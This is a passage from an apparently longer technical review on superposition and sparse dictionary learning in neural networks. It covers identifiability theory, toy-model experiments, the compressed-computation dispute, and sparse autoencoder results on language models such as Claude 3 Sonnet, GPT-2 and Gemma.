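All the decoders so far take the feature directions as given. Interpretability researchers have only the activation vectors and must infer the directions and the feature values together. Identifiability is the question of whether this is possible in principle.

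Without further assumptions it is impossible. If W is the matrix of feature directions and A is any invertible d × d matrix, then

h = Wf = (WA)(A⁻¹f),

so the directions in WA and the values A⁻¹f explain the data just as well. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives, because A⁻¹f usually has many nonzero entries where f has few.

Sparse data can reveal the directions. If one feature is active at a time, the activation vectors lie along d rays from the origin, which are the feature directions. If two are active at a time, the vectors lie in planes, one for each pair of features. The planes for "French and dog" and "French and price" intersect along the direction for "French". This only works if the layer has more than two dimensions, because in a two-dimensional layer every such plane is the entire space.

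In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that, under certain conditions, the sparse values and the directions are unique, apart from trivial changes such as the order and scale of the directions. Under those conditions, any method that obeys the sparsity limit and reconstructs the data finds the true directions.

Hillar and Sommer's general result requires a number of examples exponential in the number of directions, according to *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013). That paper proves that an efficient algorithm can recover d directions in m dimensions from about d(log d + log m) examples if the directions are nearly perpendicular and satisfy some further conditions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 22 million activation vectors, ignoring constants, which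 a language model can produce easily. The requirement is lower still without superposition, when there are no more directions than dimensions. For that case, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) shows that a number of examples proportional to the number of directions is enough if a fixed share of the values are zero.

So the assumptions are probably a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. The activation vectors have to be sums of sparse features, with little else mixed in, and the features have to occur in enough different combinations. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, only the sum of their directions would appear in the data, and no method could separate them. A theorem of this kind can establish that a dictionary is correct if the model stores its features in the assumed way, but not whether the model does so.

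### Reconstruction without recovery

Training a sparse autoencoder may not recover the true features, because its objective may have other optima. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple version that uses the same weights to encode and decode. They proved that if features become so rare that almost no input contains more than one, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder also has exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique except for the order of the latents.

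With less sparsity, the latents can have the right directions but the wrong values. In one of the paper's examples, a layer has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The autoencoder outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. In another example, with three directions 120 degrees apart, the features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

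Much of the loss in these cases, which Cui and colleagues present as limits of sparse autoencoders, occurs before the autoencoder receives the data. The layer in the first example stores only the difference between the second and third features, so values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation vector. No decoder could have recovered the original values without further information. Cui and colleagues also ran a test with 200 known features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, fewer different features activated each latent on average.

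Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without finding any of the true features. For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder has four latents along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and their opposites. On each diagonal, one of the two opposite latents responds and contributes the input's component in its direction. These components add up to exactly the input vector, even though none of the latents points along a feature.

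The false solution uses two latents for an input with one active feature, one more than the true solution needs. If the autoencoder could use only one latent at a time, that latent's decoder direction would have to be parallel to the active feature. Tang and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. Reconstruction alone does not identify the features, and a sparsity limit helps only if it is strict enough to exclude alternative solutions. Choosing the right limit requires knowing how many features are active, which nobody knows for a language model.

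Training may not find the true features even when they are the best solution. In an example from the same paper with two features and two latents, one latent responds to both features and the other never responds. The decoder returns (0.5, 0.5) whichever feature is active. Neither a small change to the encoder alone nor any change to the decoder alone reduces the error, and the unused latent receives no signal that would make it start responding. Tang and colleagues proved that similar traps exist for a broad class of patterns in which one latent responds to several features. They also connect these traps with absorption, in which one latent takes over a special case of a broader concept. For example, a latent for dogs might respond to every breed except border collies, which have their own latent.

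Their analysis replaces the real training objective with an approximation that considers one feature at a time. The approximation requires each of the d features to be active on at most 1/d of inputs, so that on average no more than one feature is active at once. Their synthetic benchmark exceeds that limit, with about ten of its 1,000 known features active at once in 768 dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's encoder direction was above 0.95.

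Two autoencoders with 16,000 latents each were trained to reconstruct data that satisfied the linear representation hypothesis exactly. One kept only its most active latents on each input and recovered 84.9% of the features. The other, a standard ReLU autoencoder, recovered none, and its best matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The difference in recovery was due solely to the sparsity mechanism.

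## Experiments on small networks with known features

The theorems show that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, given suitable directions. To find out whether training produces such directions, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features they had generated themselves, so that they could compare the trained weights with a complete list of the features.

### Squeezing sparse features through a narrow layer

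Each input in the experiment is a list of d numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each feature has an importance, Iᵢ, which determines how much an error in that feature adds to the loss.

The network compresses the d values into m numbers and then reconstructs them:

h = Wf

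f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The decoder uses the same matrix, transposed. It therefore takes the inner product of h with each feature's direction, adds a bias bᵢ and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f̂₂)² + … + I_d(f_d − f̂_d)².

For comparison, the researchers also trained a linear version without the final ReLU.

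In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always stored the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

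Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with five features in a plane, where the change is easiest to picture. When all five features are always active, the model gives perpendicular directions to the two most important and no direction to the other three. When each feature is zero on 80% of inputs, four of them form two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, all five directions form a pentagon.

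The ReLU causes this difference by removing negative interference, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane. Here a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, but longer direction vectors compensate.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so a quirk in one team's code is unlikely to explain them.

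### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

Elhage and colleagues studied when a feature shares a dimension by reducing the problem to two features and one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1. They varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and how often the features were active, from 100% of inputs down to 1%. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others.

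The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the second feature either has the dimension to itself, shares it with the first by pointing in the opposite direction, or is not represented. The boundaries between the regions looked sharp.

A short calculation, which leaves out the bias, shows where one of the boundaries comes from. If the second feature has importance I, dropping it costs I × p/3, because a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3. With opposite directions, errors occur only when both features are active. Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, which has an average square of 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is cheaper than dropping the second feature if

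p < 2I/(1 + I).

A second feature with a tenth of the first one's importance is therefore worth storing if the features are active on fewer than about 18% of inputs. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with p, but the arrangement with the lower loss switches abruptly where the two losses cross.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without a bias exactly and found another outcome. When both features are common and important, they end up with nearly the same direction, so the decoder can't separate them and returns roughly their average for both. If they are equally important, this gives a lower loss than opposite directions when each feature is active on more than about 57% of inputs.

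### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Larger networks produced a surprising regularity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this fraction the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + (wᵢ · w₂)² + … + (wᵢ · w_d)²].

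A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. Three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so each can be treated as a share of the available space.

In the trained networks, the capacities clustered at a few values, each of which corresponds to a geometric arrangement.

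| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The features formed many small groups of this kind. Each group occupied its own subspace at right angles to the others, so a feature interfered only with members of its own group. For example, when five features shared three dimensions, three of them formed a triangle and the other two formed an opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle had a capacity of 2/3 and each in the pair had 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5.

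Opposite pairs were the usual arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. A network that uses only such pairs stores 60 of the 400 features in its 30 dimensions and drops the other 340. Even the square antiprism holds fewer than three features per dimension, far below the exponential numbers in the packing theorems. Those theorems assume a fixed number of features active at once, whereas in this experiment each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing to argue that the number of features in their set-up can grow only in proportion to the width, by a factor that rises with sparsity.

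Small changes in the data can alter the geometry. Five equally important features in a plane form a regular pentagon if each is active on 5% of inputs. If one becomes rarer, the others move towards it, until the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. Training often failed to find the best arrangement in this experiment, so the researchers fitted each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Their pictures are better evidence of which arrangements give a low loss than of what a single training run will produce.

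### When sharing reduces the loss

Scherlis and colleagues studied a network simple enough to solve on paper. It has to output a single number, v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network computes Wf, squares the value of each neuron and adds the squares, but it has fewer neurons than there are features. If the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected squared error is

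(k − 1) × Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 × Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum penalises giving a feature the wrong weight, which includes dropping it, and the second penalises interference. The number k is the kurtosis, here the average fourth power of a feature. It is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large, and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

A high kurtosis makes the first penalty dominate, so storing another feature can be worth the interference. Scherlis and colleagues proved that if k is 3 or less, the best network gives whole dimensions to the most important features and drops the rest. If k is above 3, the outcome depends on a threshold λ, which is lower when the network has more dimensions:

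- If vᵢ is above λ, the feature has a dimension to itself.
- If vᵢ is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, the feature shares dimensions with others.
- If vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1), the network drops the feature.

Sparser features have higher kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and takes a random value between −1 and 1 when active, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on fewer than 60% of inputs. Features that are active on 36% of inputs share dimensions if their importance is between λ/2 and λ. For features active on 2% of inputs, the range is from about λ/45 to λ.

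This network has the same three outcomes as the one Elhage and colleagues trained, but a different geometry. All the features that share dimensions belong to one large group instead of many small ones. In a separate comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. The three outcomes therefore seem more likely to carry over to other networks than the pentagons and tetrahedra.

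### Correlated features

Real features are rarely independent, so Elhage and colleagues tested sets of features that always occur together and sets that never do. The network tended to represent features that never occur together in opposite directions. It gave features that always occur together perpendicular directions if the layer had enough room, and neighbouring directions if it had less. With still less room, it merged two such features into one direction that carried their sum and lost their difference.

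Prieto and colleagues used real text, which has much richer correlations, in the experiment that also produced the circle of months. When they compressed the 10,000 word features into 200 dimensions, the word directions clustered by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters faded in a network with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights.

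They explain the effect of weight decay by comparing two ways to handle interference. Filtering it out with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for every stored word, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored words. A network can instead keep only the m main patterns of co-occurrence, as principal component analysis does, which brings the sum down to m. Weight decay penalises large squared lengths, so it favours this second solution, in which related words have similar directions. That could explain why language models, which developers also train with weight decay, have clusters of related features.

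Both methods can operate in one network. Prieto and colleagues counted the words that a decoder could recover with a score of at least 0.5 from a network with 800 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. At that threshold, the layer holds about 5.7 recoverable words per dimension, which is superposition by any reasonable count. The correlations between words came from real text.

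Some of this recovery is closer to inference from context than to storage. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members each scored above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to zero when the network received that word alone. In 81% of the validation texts that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. A feature can therefore pass a recovery test even if the layer barely represents it when it occurs alone.

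Some regular shapes form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities. Each pair occurred only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the network's vectors for the cities contained a map of the country. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that carried the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22.4%.

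This network is most simply described by two features, the coordinates, instead of 1,000 overlapping city features. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. The circle of months does, which suggests that it comes from superposition, whereas the map must come from the task. The check is harder to apply to a language model because its training data contain correlations among nearly all concepts, and its tasks may require the same shapes.

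### Neurons that share features by accident

The compressed layers in these reconstruction experiments have no activation function, so nothing favors aligning features with their individual entries. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, features began to line up with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature if the features were common. As the features became sparser, some neurons became polysemantic while others remained monosemantic. They trained 1,000 networks at each setting and again showed only the best one from each.

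In these experiments, neurons are polysemantic because there are too few to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can also form when there are enough. Random initial weights may happen to connect two features most strongly to the same neuron. Regularisation that favours sparse activations, or noise in the neurons, then concentrates each feature on the neuron where it is already strongest, which makes the overlap permanent. They call this incidental polysemanticity and support their explanation with theory and experiments.

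Such accidents could be common. As a rough estimate, if 100 features each settled on one of 100 neurons at random, about 26 neurons would carry two or more features. With 1,000 neurons, there would still be about five pairs of features on the same neuron. A layer wide enough for all its features may therefore still have polysemantic neurons, so finding them in a wide layer does not show that it is short of space. The accidents should last longest for features that rarely occur together, because sharing a neuron then does little harm.

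The two causes need different remedies. If neurons are scarce, making them monosemantic means losing some features. Elhage and colleagues found that a penalty on hidden activations removed superposition from their networks but raised the loss. If the sharing is accidental, a different initialisation might prevent it without harming performance. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported a training and initialisation method that made small networks monosemantic, in some cases with no apparent loss of performance.

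### Computing with shared neurons

A network that reconstructs its input only has to preserve features. To test whether a trained network can also compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each of 100 features with only 40 neurons. The standard way to compute |f| takes two neurons, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), so the network could handle only 20 features if each neuron served a single feature. When the features were sparse enough, the network used neurons for more than one feature and handled more than 20.

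The researchers traced how some of this sharing worked in a network with only a little superposition. One neuron receives 2f₁ − ½f₂ and feeds the first output with a weight of ½ and the second with a weight of 2. If f₂ = −1 and f₁ = 0, the neuron's value is ½, so the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives an error of ¼. If f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an error of 4. Another neuron more than cancels this error by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever f₁ is positive, and a ReLU on the output turns the negative result into zero.

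It is hard to measure how much computation this sharing adds, because making the features sparser also makes the task easier. A lower loss at high sparsity is therefore not evidence of superposition by itself. A later series of experiments used a baseline to address this but had a different problem.

### The compressed-computation dispute

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method that splits a network's weights into components. One test case was a network with 50 neurons, trained to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs, a task they called compressed computation. A fixed random matrix places the inputs along 100 nearly perpendicular directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The stream carries the xᵢ terms past the neurons, which have to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

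Without superposition, the network could use one neuron for each of 50 functions and drop the other 50. When an input is active, it takes a random value between −1 and 1, so the average squared error of a dropped function is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 functions, the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

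Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the advantage. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so reading one input from the residual stream also picks up small amounts of the others. The neurons therefore face a different task from the intended one. Algebraically, they have to fit

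y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes each input into the targets of the others. If M were responsible for the low loss, the advantage should disappear without it. Bhagat and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They trained the network with M set to zero, and it no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- They took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss immediately went back to the baseline, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a good solution.
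- They replaced M with random matrices of different sizes. The loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, and then rose again.

The second experiment rules out the most natural defence of the original interpretation. The third fits the original network well, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√1,000, also about 0.03. The directions that the neurons read and wrote also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M had its largest eigenvalues.

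Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network used the mixing. Weights they derived from M alone beat the baseline and reproduced the general pattern, but did not match the trained network's full advantage. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence against computation in superposition in this network.

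Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection, along with the mixing, and looked for a way to produce genuine computation in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim had worked on both earlier papers. The network computed only 50 of the 100 functions when trained with the usual squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

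The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01. To measure how evenly the network spread its errors, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the 100 functions' errors by their mean. A network that computes half of the functions perfectly and drops the rest scores about 1. With squared error the score was 0.999, and with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046.

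They also worked out how the network trained on the fourth power does it. Each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, through weights of about 0.34. Its weights to all other neurons are about −0.02, so the ReLU switches those neurons off when the input is positive. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but two codewords typically share at most one neuron. The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, the linear map that best undoes the encoding.

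An intervention confirmed that the codewords identify the inputs. When the researchers placed one input's activations on the neurons of another input's codeword, the network's largest output belonged to the second input in every pair they tested. They also replaced all the weights with ones specified by only the codewords and three numbers. The resulting network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that drops half of the functions.

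This is good evidence that one small trained network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The code also resembles the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues used in their proofs. However, the network returns only about 81% of the correct value when a single input is active, because smaller outputs reduce interference with the inactive functions. In a version with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, but the researchers did not check whether the same kind of code was responsible.

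Elhage and colleagues obtained superposition with squared error in their reconstruction experiments, so those results do not depend on the loss in the way this one does. The difference may be partly due to the ReLU on their networks' output, which can remove interference, while this network's output is linear. Language models train on yet another loss, the log-probability of the correct next token, and these experiments do not indicate which of the two solutions that loss favours.

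In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)". They wanted to see whether training would produce overlapping channels of neurons similar to those in Adler and Shavit's construction. Looking only at the signs of the weights, they found such channels far more often than expected by chance. As the formulas grew, the channels no longer fit in the layer and accuracy broke down.

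### Features supplied by the experimenter

In all the clear cases of superposition here, the researchers chose the features and trained the network to recover them or compute with them. The experiments prove that training can produce superposition under these conditions. They can't show that a language model has more features than dimensions, because the researchers designed them to have more features than dimensions. For example, the network with 30 dimensions has 400 features because the researchers generated 400 numbers for each input.

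The researchers know that the small network's five features vary independently, so its pentagon of directions isn't ambiguous. Without that knowledge, a pentagon inside a language model would be as ambiguous as the circle of weekdays.

The loss is also part of the design. It penalizes errors in reconstructing every feature on the list, in proportion to the feature's importance. A language model has to preserve a property of the text only if that property helps predict what comes next. Most of the properties a researcher could list may not help, and others may help only in combination.

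Elhage and colleagues argued that the best test of small networks is whether they match observations of real ones, and pointed out some similarities. In the absolute-value network, for example, many neurons had one dominant feature and several weaker ones. Such neurons would look monosemantic only at their strongest activations, as researchers had reported for neurons in language models. The match is encouraging, but polysemantic neurons have other possible causes.

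Known features are more useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can check a method's output against them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test methods that decompose weights. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already run a similar test of learned dictionaries. They generated data from known features and had some success recovering them with a sparse autoencoder before turning to language models, where they had no list of true features to check against.

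## Sparse dictionaries trained on language models, and their controls

The sparse autoencoder is the main tool researchers use to find a language model's features, and its results on real models are the best-known evidence that language models use superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each latent in the dictionary:

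aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the vector that reads latent i, and bᵢ is a bias. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the latents' directions vᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector c:

ĥ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n + c

Training adjusts all of these vectors and biases to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n).

The second term, an L1 penalty, keeps the strengths small. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

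The earlier version of this objective counts the active latents, but that count changes in whole steps and so gives no useful gradient for training. Training therefore penalises the sum of the latents' strengths instead, which shrinks them. Suppose one latent with a direction of length 1 could rebuild h exactly at strength s. The autoencoder chooses the strength a that minimises (s − a)² + λa, which is s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength that should be 2 becomes 1.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes zero. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders keep the k largest strengths on each input and set the rest to zero, BatchTopK autoencoders apply such a limit across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent.

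The researcher chooses the layer, the penalty or limit, and the number of latents, n (the dictionary's width). The autoencoder receives only activation vectors, never the text or the model's output.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several more powerful ways to learn a dictionary before settling on the autoencoder. They chose it because it can handle billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot access.

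### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations. The neurons were still polysemantic, even in models where only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition.

They explained this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but guesses among three tokens in the other contexts, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model guesses between two tokens in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

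"Towards Monosemanticity" studies a trained transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. It describes dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion of the transformer's activation vectors, and analyses one with 4,096 latents in detail.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing latents at high values made the model produce text that matched their interpretations. No single neuron matches the latent, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A dictionary for a second transformer, which differed only in its random seed, contained a similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

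The researchers had picked this latent because it was easy to check, so they also tested the dictionary as a whole. A human rater found its latents far easier to interpret than neurons. Working from written descriptions, Claude identified which tokens a latent makes more likely with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss. The widest dictionary, with a weaker penalty, kept 94.5%.

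Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in different languages, and some responded to images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Changing latents for deception or sycophancy changed the model's output accordingly.

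*Scaling Monosemanticity* starts from the linear representation and superposition hypotheses and presents dictionary learning as the natural method for anyone who accepts them. It does not infer from these results that the layers hold more features than they have dimensions, even though the dictionaries are much wider than the layers and their latents are interpretable and can steer the model.

### Counting latents

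The researchers chose the number of latents, 34 million, partly according to their computing budget, so it is not a count of the model's features. In their scaling tests, the best width rose with the available computation, so a larger budget would have called for a wider dictionary for the same model.

About 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding inactive latents does not give a stable count either, since the number that remain rises with the width, from roughly 1.0 million to 2.7 million to 11.7 million in the three dictionaries.

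Some of the growth comes from splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A researcher could count each of these as a separate feature or treat them all as one word in different contexts.

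### Absorption without superposition

Splitting is fairly harmless to interpretation when the narrow latents are easy to recognise, but absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and looked for latents that track a word's first letter. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead.

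The model could still identify the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues had trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S", and the direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with it. This was about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers removed the latent's component along the probe's direction.

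The penalty on strengths explains why training leads to absorption. For example, suppose the feature "starts with S" points along (1, 0) and the feature for the word "short" points along (0, 1). The activation vector is (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for other words that start with S. A dictionary with the two true directions needs both latents at strength 1 to rebuild (1, 1), for a total of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild (1, 1) by itself at a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the one with the changed latent has a lower penalty.

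This example has two features in two dimensions and no superposition. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the same effect by training an autoencoder on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which one latent takes over completely.

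### Dictionaries that are neither complete nor atomic

The inference from wide dictionaries would be stronger if, at some width, a dictionary contained every feature exactly once. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a width using eight dictionaries for one 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small.

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
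|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 40 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

Each doubling of the dictionary's width helps slightly less than the last, but the gains do not suddenly level off. Lewis Smith had suggested that they might once a dictionary was large enough to hold all the true features.

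To find out what the extra latents contribute, the researchers moved them one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding a latent makes the reconstruction worse if it duplicates something the smaller dictionary already represents, because the same information then counts twice, but improves it if the latent adds something new. Some latents did improve it, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

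Larger dictionaries had a different problem, which was that their latents could be partly broken down into simpler directions. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a large dictionary. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries similar in size to the second autoencoder. The decomposition was approximate, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions.

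Combinations like these can produce a wide, interpretable dictionary without any superposition. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller version of the earlier coloured shapes example, using three colours and three shapes. Suppose a network stores the six properties along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary with six latents uses two of them for a blue square, at a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one, at a strength of 1.41, as in the example of absorption. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary. Its nine latents, in six dimensions, each have a clear meaning, and adding the "blue square" direction to an activation vector would make the network treat the object as blue and square. The dictionary would therefore pass the tests of interpretability and steering, although the network stores only six properties,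 in perpendicular directions.

The Einstein result does not show that GPT-2 is like this. The second dictionary had 2,304 entries, three times GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so breaking the latents down still left more of them than dimensions, but the researchers had also chosen the size of this dictionary.

### Different seeds, different latents

If activation vectors satisfied the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, every training run that found the best dictionary would find the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if matching by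 reading vector and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7 for both.

Dictionaries with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning did not guarantee that a latent would appear in another dictionary.

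The figures depend on the type of autoencoder. These dictionaries used TopK, while autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their latents. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared.

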